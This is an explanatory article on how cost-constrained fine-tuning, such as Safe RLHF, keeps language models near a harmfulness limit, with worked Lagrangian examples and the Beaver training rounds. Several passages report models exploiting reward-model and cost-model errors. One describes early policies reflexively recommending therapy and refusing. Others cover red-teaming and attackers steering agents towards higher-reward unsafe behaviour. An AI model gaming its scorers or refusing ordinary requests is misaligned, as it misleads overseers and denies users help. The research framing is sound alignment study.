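# Why cost-constrained fine-tuning leaves language models close to the safety limit

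## How a safety limit becomes a penalty weight in fine-tuning

Cost-constrained fine-tuning methods train a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harmfulness score under a set limit. Training uses two learned scores, a reward that rates how helpful a response is and a cost that rates how harmful it is. Developers choose the cost limit, and the training procedure uses it to adjust a penalty weight. This weight, also called the multiplier and usually written λ (lambda), sets how much reward is needed to offset one point of cost. It rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while the average cost is below it.

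When the model is well under its limit, the penalty shrinks and helpfulness counts for relatively more. As a side effect, the average cost tends to drift back up towards the limit. The strength of this effect varies a good deal between published experiments, and some models end far below their limits. The explanation draws on how developers train language models on human judgements and how engineers optimise one quantity while capping another.

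### Learning from human preferences

Cost-constrained fine-tuning usually starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps used for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. First, contractors write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and a pretrained model learns to imitate those answers. Next, contractors rank between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a single number, higher for responses ranked higher. Finally, the language model answers a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model at this stage the policy, meaning a probability distribution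 over responses to each prompt.

The reward model learns from comparisons through a simple formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If responses A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and with a gap of 2, the higher-reward response has about an 88% chance of being preferred. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, and Ouyang and colleagues had to fix the zero point by convention. An arbitrary zero is harmless for a reward but a problem for a cost, because a limit such as "stay below zero" is meaningless until the zero point is defined. Methods that set a cost limit therefore need extra information to fix that point. Safe RLHF, an early method of this kind,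 uses labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe.

A reward model also makes mistakes, and a policy trained against it for long enough will learn to exploit them. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparison data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, trained policies against one model and checked them with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to roughly 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the held-out one, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to the model it was trained against.

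The common safeguard is a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift as the average, over responses the policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. A coefficient β sets how heavily drift is penalized. In practice β can be tiny. Bai and colleagues set it to 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

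### Why harmlessness got its own score

A single reward works poorly when a user asks for something dangerous, because a more complete answer is also more harmful. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. They acknowledged this mismatch and left the harder design decisions to later work.

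Bai and colleagues collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness. A scoring model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other, so the two sets of judgements conflict. Training one scorer on both sets worked reasonably well, but the balance between them was delicate. Earlier in the project, many policies had learned to recommend therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers' explanation was that refusing is easy to learn and already earns close to the best possible harmlessness score, while being helpful takes much more skill. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which in effect adjusted the trade-off between the two aims by hand.

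Meta's researchers trained two reward models for *Llama 2* (2023), one for helpfulness and one for safety, reasoning that it can be hard for a single model to score both well. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues found that judging the two separately also helped human annotators. Agreement between annotators was modestly higher, at 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, compared with 61.65% for a single overall preference. The rate at which the researchers approved annotators' work differed more, falling from at least 90% with separate judgments to below 80% with a single preference.

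Evidence on the trained models is more mixed. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which introduced a large dataset with separate labels, reports that models trained on two preferences clearly beat models trained on one. But the two-preference models also used the multiplier method, so the comparison changes two things at once. Tanwar and Anatasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied the scoring stage alone. They trained 54 reward models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. On test items that at least one of the two specialists (the models trained on one kind of data) scored correctly, the mixed models were right only about 57% of the time for helpfulness tasks and 62% for harmlessness tasks. This is a demanding test, since two specialists that often disagree will between them get most items right. The models were also small, from the GPT-2 and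 SmolLM2 families, whereas Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models handled both kinds of data together better. The accuracy argument for separate scores may therefore weaken with scale, but setting a limit on harmfulness would still require a separate harmfulness score.

### The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

With a separate cost, developers can state their aim as an optimisation problem. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, write it with a limit of zero; with a general limit $d$ it reads

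$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d.$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, $r$ is the reward and $c$ is the cost. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts and the policy's responses to them, and the KL term is also averaged over prompts. The left side of the condition, $\mathbb{E}[c]$, is the expected cost.

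The form is much older than language models. It comes from constrained Markov decision processes, the subject of Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). A Markov decision process describes an agent that moves through a series of states, choosing an action in each and collecting rewards. The constrained version also sets limits on other quantities. For example, the controller of a communication network may have to minimize delay while keeping data loss below a limit. InstructGPT-style fine-tuning is an unusually short case because the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the episode ends after that one action.

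To solve such a problem, researchers usually fold the limit into the objective. The result is the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The bracket at the end is the expected cost minus the limit, and λ is the penalty per unit of excess. Training maximises $L$ over policies while minimising it over λ. This enforces the limit because, if a policy exceeds it, increasing λ lowers $L$ without bound, so no such policy can be optimal. If a policy is under the limit, the bracket is negative and any positive λ would raise $L$, so the minimising choice is λ = 0, which leaves only the original objective.

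The penalty form is also practical, because a developer who already has an RLHF pipeline needs to add only a cost model and one adjustable number, λ. Since averages add, $\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[c]$ equals $\mathbb{E}[r - \lambda c]$, and the leftover term $\lambda d$ does not depend on the policy. For any given λ, the constrained problem is therefore ordinary RLHF with $r - \lambda c$ in place of the reward. At λ = 2, for example, a response with reward 5 and cost 1 gets a combined score of 3. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this fit between cost and reward as a reason why limits on expected cost are popular.

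### Two alternating updates

What remains is to find λ. The standard approach, primal-dual training, alternates between two updates. In the first, λ stays fixed and the reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy on $r - \lambda c$, less the KL penalty. In the second, the policy stays fixed and λ moves in proportion to the excess:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\mathbb{E}[c] - d)\big),$$

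where η (eta) is a small step size and a sample of recent responses supplies the estimate of $\mathbb{E}[c]$. Suppose λ is 1, η is 0.1 and the expected cost is 2 above the limit. The multiplier rises to 1.2, and the next policy update penalises cost more heavily. If the expected cost then drops to 3 below the limit, the multiplier falls to 0.9. The floor at zero matters because a negative λ would pay the model for being harmful.

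Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the multiplier as a learned penalty weight for constraint violation. A developer could instead fix the weight in advance, but would then not know what expected cost it will produce. With the multiplier method, the developer chooses the expected cost and training finds the weight.

One might hope to find the right price once and then drop the alternation. In general that fails. As the essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains, several policies can tie for best at the correct λ, and some of the tied policies break the limit. The correct policy may have to randomise between two actions in exact proportions, and the price alone does not determine the proportions. The KL penalty removes this obstacle for language models. With β above zero there is exactly one best policy for each λ, which follows from a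 formula that Du and colleagues give:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Fine-tuning scales each response's probability under the reference model up or down according to the response's combined score. In principle, one fixed penalty weight is therefore enough for a language model, but finding it is difficult.

### What kind of limit it is

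"The model must be safe" can mean at least three things, which lead to very different mathematics. The strictest reading is that every response to every prompt must have a cost below the limit. Dai et al. and Du et al. both start with this requirement but drop it as too hard to train for. Part of the difficulty is that the exponential in the formula above is never zero, so as long as λ is finite, any unsafe response the reference model could produce keeps a nonzero probability.

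Both groups settle for a limit on the average cost, as cost-constrained fine-tuning normally does. A third, intermediate kind of limit applies to the worst responses. It can cap the probability of a harmful response, or the average cost among the worst few per cent of responses, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). Bai and colleagues remarked in a footnote that penalising bad behaviour more strongly than their raw score did might improve a model's worst outputs.

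The three can differ widely. Suppose that 99 of 100 responses have a cost of −1, one has a cost of 20, and the limit is zero.

| Demand | Condition | Result for the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Every response is safe | $c(x,y) \le 0$ for every response | Fails: one response costs 20 |
| The average is under the limit | $\mathbb{E}[c] \le 0$ | Passes: the average is −0.79 |
| The worst responses are bounded | Average cost of the worst 5% is at most 0 | Fails: that average is 3.2 |

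When a cost model gives safe responses scores below zero, a limit on the average cost doesn't guarantee that high-cost responses are rare, because the negative scores can offset the costs of harmful responses. Wachi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming costs between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, if the average is at most 0.01, then at most 2% of responses can have a cost of 0.5 or more.

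A single multiplier responds only to the average, so it cannot distinguish these situations. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes the standard set-up in general for pooling the risk from all states into one global constraint and so failing to guarantee safety in any particular state. Bista also warns that a policy may break even the average limit while the multiplier is still adjusting, so the method cannot replace a filter that blocks individual unsafe outputs.

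Under the update rule, λ stays fixed only when the expected cost equals the limit, or when λ is zero and the cost is at or under the limit. The rule does not determine which of these states a real model will reach, or how close to the limit it will end up. Nor does it guarantee steady progress toward either state, because the policy and λ keep changing in response to each other and either can overshoot. A model that settles under its limit may still give some users very harmful answers, and the average cost does not show how many such answers there are or how harmful they are.

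## A two-response example: why the best permitted policy sits at the limit

A case small enough to solve by hand shows where the expected cost ends up when training works perfectly. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The careful answer has reward 1 and cost −1, and the full answer has reward 3 and cost +3. The policy is then a single number $p$, the probability of giving the full answer, and the two averages are

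$$\mathbb{E}[c] = -(1-p) + 3p = -1 + 4p, \qquad \mathbb{E}[r] = (1-p) + 3p = 1 + 2p.$$

With a limit of 0, any $p$ up to 1/4 is allowed. Reward rises with $p$, so the best choice is $p = 1/4$, which gives an expected reward of 1.5 and an expected cost of 0. If a response with a cost above zero counts as unsafe, as in Safe RLHF, one response in four is unsafe.

In this example, a policy whose expected cost is below the limit can earn more reward without breaking the limit. At $p = 0.1$ the expected cost is −0.6 and the expected reward is 1.2. Replacing one sixth of that policy's answers with full answers raises $p$ to 1/4, which raises the expected reward to 1.5 and brings the expected cost exactly to the limit. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the same mixing step to prove a general theorem for constrained Markov decision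 processes with finitely many states and actions. If every policy that maximises reward without regard to the limit breaks the limit, then every best permitted policy has an expected cost equal to the limit. Otherwise, mixing in a little of an unconstrained best policy would raise the reward while keeping the expected cost within the limit. The argument still holds with a KL penalty, because the penalty for a mixture is never more than the weighted average of the penalties for its parts.

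### The policy for a fixed multiplier

Without a KL penalty, no value of λ makes $p = 1/4$ the unique optimum. The combined score $\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[c]$ equals $1 + \lambda + (2 - 4\lambda)p$, so the best policy always gives the full answer when λ is below 0.5 and never gives it when λ is above 0.5. When λ is exactly 0.5, every value of $p$ gives the same score.

Now add a KL penalty with weight β = 1 and a reference model that gives each answer half the time. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the best policy under such a penalty by rearranging the objective. With $r - \lambda c$ in place of the reward, the same steps give

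$$\mathbb{E}[r - \lambda c] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_\lambda(x)].$$

Here $\pi_\lambda$ is the policy in the formula from Du and colleagues, and $Z_\lambda(x)$ is the number that divides the formula's right-hand side so that the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. $Z_\lambda(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, so training can only affect the first term on the right. That term reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi$ matches $\pi_\lambda$, so $\pi_\lambda$ is the best policy.

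In the example β is 1 and the equal reference probabilities cancel, so each answer's probability is proportional to $e^{r - \lambda c}$ and

$$p = \frac{e^{3 - 3\lambda}}{e^{1 + \lambda} + e^{3 - 3\lambda}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{4\lambda - 2}}.$$

At λ = 0 the model gives the full answer about 88% of the time, and the expected cost is about 2.52. For $p$ to equal $1/4$, the exponential in the denominator must equal 3, so λ = (2 + ln 3)/4 ≈ 0.775. A stricter limit of −0.5 allows only $p = 1/8$, so the exponential must equal 7 and λ rises to about 0.986.

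| Limit | λ | Probability of the full answer | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.986 | 0.125 | −0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 0.775 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2.8 | 0 | 0.881 | 2.52 | 2.76 |

In general, raising λ never raises the expected cost of the best policy. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. At $p = 1/4$ that variance is 3, so raising λ by 0.01 lowers the expected cost by about 0.03. A developer who can compute these averages can therefore find λ by repeatedly halving an interval. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024)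 proves that the best λ and the best policy are unique if some policy keeps the expected cost strictly below the limit and the cost varies between responses to the same prompt. If both answers in the example had the same cost, λ would have no effect on the policy.

### Either λ is zero or the limit is met exactly

The last row of the table is an exception. The model's expected cost is about 2.52 with no penalty at all, so any limit above that makes no difference to the solution. The policy stays inside the limit and λ is zero. For any limit between −1 and 2.52, λ is positive and the best policy meets the limit exactly. Such a limit is called binding. The rule that covers both cases is complementary slackness:

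$$\lambda^\star\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[c] - d\big) = 0,$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the best permitted policy, $\lambda^\star$ is the best multiplier and $d$ is the limit. A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so either λ is zero or the expected cost equals the limit.

Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, give a short proof. Write $f(\pi)$ for the expected reward minus the KL charge, and $L$ for the Lagrangian. Their argument, restated for a maximisation problem, is

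$$f(\pi^\star) = \max_\pi L(\pi, \lambda^\star) \;\ge\; L(\pi^\star, \lambda^\star) = f(\pi^\star) - \lambda^\star\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[c] - d\big) \;\ge\; f(\pi^\star).$$

The first equality holds for this kind of problem when some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit. The final step holds because λ is never negative and a permitted policy never exceeds the limit. Since the chain starts and ends with the same number, every step must be an equality, so the product is zero. The condition on the limit fails when the limit is −1, because only the policy that never gives the full answer is then allowed, and no finite λ produces that policy.

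Boyd and Vandenberghe show that the multiplier $\lambda^\star$ is also the rate at which the best achievable value of the objective improves as the limit loosens. In the example, $\lambda^\star$ is 0.775 at a limit of 0, so loosening the limit to 0.1 should improve the objective by about 0.0775. The actual improvement is about 0.076, as $p$ rises from 0.25 to 0.275. Of the 0.775 gained per unit of loosened limit, 0.5 is extra reward and 0.275 is a smaller KL penalty, because the policy moves back towards the reference model's even split. Past a limit of 1, further loosening moves the policy away from the reference model again, and the growing KL penalty offsets part of the extra reward. At an expected cost of 2.52, the two effects cancel and the multiplier is zero.

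### What can leave a real run off the limit

The calculation assumes exact averages, the right λ and a policy that can take any value of $p$, but training estimates the averages from samples. If 64 responses are sampled from the policy with $p = 1/4$, their average cost has a standard error of about 0.22, so the measured cost will often be 0.2 above or below the limit even when the true cost is exactly at the limit. Errors in the measured cost lead to errors in λ. If λ is 0.70 instead of the correct 0.775, the expected cost is 0.24, and if λ is 0.85, it is −0.21.

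A weak KL penalty makes the policy much more sensitive to errors in λ. With β at 0.001, the value Bai and colleagues used, the correct λ in the example is about 0.5003. If the policy reached its exact optimum, setting λ 0.001 too high would lower the expected cost to −0.98, and setting it 0.001 too low would raise the expected cost to 2.79.

The multiplier λ can also lag behind its target. Suppose each update changes λ by 0.1 times the excess cost, and training finds the best policy for each new λ. Starting from λ = 0, five updates raise it to 0.69, and the expected cost is still 0.29, above the limit. Starting from λ = 2, five updates lower it only to 1.51, and the expected cost is −0.93. λ falls slowly because the cost in this example can't go below −1, so each update lowers λ by at most 0.1. A developer who starts with a heavy penalty and stops early can therefore end up with an expected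 cost well below the limit, even when the limit is binding. Larger steps shorten the lag but can make λ overshoot its target.

Finally, the network may be unable to express the best policy. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that methods of this family find the optimum only "up to an LLM parametrization gap". *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows that its method brings a neural-network policy to within a distance of the optimum that depends on estimation error and on the limits of what the network can express. In an extreme version of the example, the model must always give the same answer. Its only permitted choice is then the careful one, which leaves a full point of slack.

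In experiments on simulated control tasks, agents have finished both above the cost limit and well below it. In *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), an agent trained with a multiplier on a racing task finished above its cost limit at all three limits tried. Its final cost was 33.8 under a limit of 15 and 40.7 under a limit of 25. Two of the three settings had a single run each, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens. On a navigation task, Fan and colleagues found that two existing methods settled well below the limit. Neither method learns a multiplier, so finishing below the limit isn't unique to multiplier training.

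### Is unused slack a loss?

If the limit states what the developers consider acceptable, a model with slack is less helpful than it could acceptably be. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B under a limit of 0, using a method that learns from pairs of responses ranked by $r - \lambda c$. With λ = 1, the model had an average cost of −9.47 and an average reward of 2.90. With λ = 0.4, the cost was −0.58 and the reward 4.26. Both models met the limit, but lowering λ from 1 to 0.4 raised the average reward by about 0.15 points for each point of slack removed.

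Chittepu and colleagues saw the same pattern without retraining a model. They sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$. Once λ was high enough to satisfy the limit, raising it further only reduced the helpfulness score. But GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the selected responses for helpfulness and harmlessness barely changed with λ. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o-mini's tendency to merge the two qualities, as its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned reward and cost scores. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much of the lost helpfulness a user would notice.

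Fan and colleagues point out that using up slack helps only when changes that raise the cost also raise the reward. Yet their training method pushes the cost up whenever it is below the limit. In the example with a limit of 2.8, it would push the cost past 2.52, making the model more harmful and lowering the objective. Their theorem excludes this case by assumption, so a developer using the method needs to know beforehand that the limit is binding. Ordinary multiplier training avoids the problem because λ cannot go below zero.

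The main objection to using all the slack is that the limit or the cost may be measured incorrectly. Suppose the full answer's true cost is 4 and the cost model scores it at 3. The policy with $p = 1/4$ then has a true expected cost of 0.25 and breaks the limit. A policy with $p = 0.2$ would still just meet the limit and gives up only 0.1 of reward. Such errors are unlikely to average out, because training favours responses whose cost the cost model underestimates, just as it exploits errors in a reward model. Chittepu and colleagues also warn that a λ chosen on one set of prompts may not suit the prompts that users send. They suggest estimating λ on many resampled sets and using a value near the top of the range, which deliberately creates slack, but they don't analyse how well this works.

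A policy at the limit also has no margin for disturbances. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) studied control agents whose observations an attacker can slightly alter. Any policy that gets more reward than the best permitted one must break the limit, since otherwise it would be the best permitted policy. An attacker can therefore make an agent unsafe by steering it towards higher reward, and its performance will look normal or better. In the two-answer example, anything that pushes $p$ above 1/4 raises the reward and breaks the limit, so a developer who monitored only the reward would see an improvement.

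The limit may also not match what the developers intended. A limit on the average lets safe answers offset unsafe ones, on one prompt or across several. Developers who would not accept one unsafe answer in four have therefore set the wrong limit here. For them, slack has some value even though it gives up helpfulness, because in this example it means fewer unsafe answers.

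## Safe RLHF and the Beaver models

Safe RLHF brought the multiplier method to language models. Dai and colleagues at Peking University released it in October 2023 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. As far as they know, nobody had combined RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning before. They started with Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model with seven billion parameters that gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts, and applied the method three times in succession. They named the resulting models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

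According to the *Beaver Model Card*, PKU-Alignment built Beaver to study the safety of language models, and the model's licence rules out commercial use. Its training covered only single-turn conversations. The results are therefore weak evidence about how a cost limit would work in a product with real users.

### A cost score with a meaningful zero

Annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, which include hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. They then ranked pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, an answer that describes how to prepare ranks higher for helpfulness, while a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

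The cost model learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the safe/unsafe labels. For a pair in which the more harmful response has cost $c_w$ and the less harmful one has cost $c_l$, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma(c_w - c_l)\;-\;\log \sigma(s_w c_w)\;-\;\log \sigma(s_l c_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $s$ is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking loss, which is small when the more harmful response has the higher cost. The other two terms are small when unsafe responses have positive costs and safe responses have negative ones.

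The two-answer example shows how these terms fix the zero point. Suppose the full answer (labelled unsafe) has cost 3 and the careful answer (labelled safe) has cost −1. The ranking term is 0.018 and the other two add 0.362, for a total loss of 0.380. Now add 2 to both costs. The gap is still 4, so the ranking term doesn't change. But the careful answer now has cost 1 despite its safe label, and the total loss rises to 1.338.

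Dai and colleagues interpret the label terms as comparisons with an imaginary response that has a cost of zero, exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. An unsafe label means the response is more harmful than the imaginary one, and a safe label means it is less harmful. On this reading, a cost of 3 corresponds to a predicted 95% chance of an unsafe label, and a cost of −3 to about 5%.

Safe RLHF also reports a test without the label terms, in which a network was trained only on the first round's harmlessness rankings. It correctly predicted 69.5% of the rankings on the test set but only 55.4% of the safety labels, while the full cost model for that round reached 74.47% and 95.62%. The rankings-only network's costs for safe and unsafe responses overlapped so much that moving the threshold away from zero would not have helped. This is probably because the annotators only compared responses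 to the same prompt, so the training data contained little information about whether a bad answer to one prompt was worse than a bad answer to another. A limit on the average cost requires costs that are comparable across prompts.

The researchers also tried using labels alone, with the raw output of a safe/unsafe classifier as the cost. This improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. They argue that the rankings give the direction of improvement and the labels give the threshold. A classifier learns only whether a response is safe, so little in its training teaches it to distinguish a mildly harmful answer from a severely harmful one.

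### From every response to an average with an offset

The team considered it too hard to train for the requirement that every response be safe, so they constrained the average cost instead. This constraint has the same form as the reward objective. The expected cost plus an offset must be at most zero, so an offset of 3 sets a cost limit of −3. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third.

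The paper introduces the offset as a way to control the probability of harmful responses. In their conference slides, Dai and colleagues say it is used "to overshoot the constraint". Because the constraint applies only to the average cost, it makes sense to aim below the line dividing safe from unsafe responses, but safe responses can still compensate for unsafe ones. If 70% of responses have a cost of −6 and 30% have a cost of 4, the average is still −3.

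Harmless everyday prompts make the problem worse. PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, the model card for the first round's cost model, gives an example in which a reply to "hello" that offers help has a cost of −10.75. In that round, 1,448 of the 5,318 prompts, or 27%, were unrelated to safety. If the answers to all of these scored as low as that reply, a limit of 0 would let the answers to the remaining prompts average about 4, which is well into the unsafe range. With a limit of −3, the remaining answers would have to average about −0.1. Other ordinary answers may not score as low, so the real effect was probably smaller. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this offsetting "safety compensation" and presents a later method that targets it.

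A limit of −3 also doesn't mean the same thing for every cost model. The team later trained a unified cost model on data from all three rounds, and it gives the same greeting a cost of −7.66 in PKU-Alignment's published example. Each round of Safe RLHF used a newly trained cost model, and from the second round on, training also penalised large scores, which tends to pull costs towards zero. So although the second and third rounds had the same numerical limit, one may have been stricter than the other.

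### A multiplier that never reaches zero

Safe RLHF doesn't use the additive update for λ described earlier. With $d$ again standing for the limit, its rule is

$$\ln\lambda \;\leftarrow\; \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c] - d\big),$$

where α is a step size. This is the same gradient step applied to the logarithm of λ, and the extra factor of λ comes from the chain rule. In terms of λ itself, each update multiplies it by $e^{\alpha\lambda(\mathbb{E}[c]-d)}$. That factor is always positive, so λ can approach zero but never reach it, and the rule needs no floor.

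Each update changes λ by roughly α times the excess cost times λ squared, so λ barely changes when it is small and changes faster as it grows. The table shows how many updates it takes for λ to double when the expected cost stays 1 above the limit and both rules use a step size of 0.01.

| Change in λ | Safe RLHF's rule | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | about 500 updates | 10 updates |
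| 0.5 to 1 | about 100 updates | 50 updates |
| 1 to 2 | about 50 updates | 100 updates |
| 2 to 4 | about 25 updates | 200 updates |

By the same arithmetic, if the expected cost stays 3 below the limit, λ falls from 1 to about 0.1 in 300 updates. If the cost then rises to 1 above the limit and stays there, λ takes about 900 updates to return to 1. A long safe stretch can therefore leave the penalty too weak when the policy becomes more harmful. The opposite problem occurs when λ is large, because a cost that stays above the limit makes λ grow faster and faster.

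The rule also needs an estimate of the expected cost, so the team used a moving average of recent scores from the cost model. Averaging reduces the noise from individual batches but adds a delay. Suppose the average covers ten batches, and the six oldest scored 2 above the limit while the four newest scored 2 below it. The average is still 0.4 above the limit, so λ keeps rising even though the current policy already satisfies the constraint.

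The policy update has its own peculiarity. Safe RLHF divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, which keeps the training signal from growing with the multiplier. At λ = 1 the reward and the cost count equally, and at λ = 4 the cost has 80% of the weight. In the conference version, the KL penalty is charged to both the reward and the cost, so relative to $r - \lambda c$ it grows with λ as well. Leaving aside an extra training term that keeps the model close to its original instruction data, the best policy for a given λ becomes

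$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta\,(1+\lambda)}\right).$$

In the two-answer example with β = 1, the multiplier that meets a limit of 0 is now about 1.07 instead of 0.775. Raising λ also has a diminishing effect, and the probability of the full answer never falls below about 1.8%. With β = 0.1, the value used in all three rounds, that floor is far too low to matter in the example. The October 2023 version by Dai and colleagues gives the same β but applies half of the penalty to each score, which makes the total penalty half as large. Anyone reproducing the method has to choose between the two penalties.

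Multiplier methods depend heavily on their settings. The same research group develops OmniSafe, a library of constrained reinforcement learning algorithms. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of OmniSafe's documentation, explains that a large starting value or learning rate for λ can lead to low reward, while small ones can lead to violations of the limit. The Beaver team changed both settings between rounds.

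### Three rounds of training

Each round began with new prompts and responses from the latest model. Annotators labelled and ranked the responses, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models, then fine-tuned the language model with Safe RLHF. Before the second and third rounds, they also red-teamed the model, trying to provoke harmful answers, and added the successful attacks to the prompts. The KL penalty applied to drift from the previous round's model, so three rounds could move the model further from Alpaca-7B than one round with the same penalty.

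| | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 | Beaver-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Prompts | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |
| Of which from red-teaming | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Unsafe share of responses in the labelled pairs | 51% | 30% | 11% |
| Cost model's accuracy on safety labels | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

On the evaluation prompts, annotators flagged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The prompts covered the 14 harm categories and included a tenth of the red-team attacks from each phase, so they were harder than those in ordinary use. Human evaluators also compared the models' answers directly, and Dai and colleagues converted the results to Elo ratings, which are used in chess. Beaver-v3 gained about 364 points over Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale,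 evaluators would prefer its answer about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

This is a large improvement on both counts, but it can't all be attributed to the multiplier. Each round also brought new attacks, labels and scoring models, and the limit became stricter after the first round. Some of the improvement was on specific weaknesses that red-teaming had exposed. For example, Beaver-v1 wrote a program that used race to decide whether someone was a good government official, while Beaver-v3 refused the same request.

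The researchers do see the multiplier's effect in the third round. They write that the model was by then safe enough that training tended to maintain its harmlessness rather than increase it. In their plots of reward against cost, Beaver-v3's responses moved towards higher reward, while most kept a cost below zero, which counts as safe. A falling λ would produce this pattern, although a better reward model or the changed prompts could have contributed.

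The cost models' accuracy fell from 95.62% in the first round to about 85% later. The later models weren't necessarily worse, because each round had its own data, and responses from a safer model under attack are probably harder to classify. But the later accuracy is more worrying than it looks, because the mix of labels also changed. In the third round's data, 89% of the responses in the labelled pairs were safe. If the test set had the same mix, a classifier that called every response safe would have beaten the cost model's 85.88%. In the first round, that classifier would have been right less than half the time, so the cost model's 95.62% was a large improvement over it.

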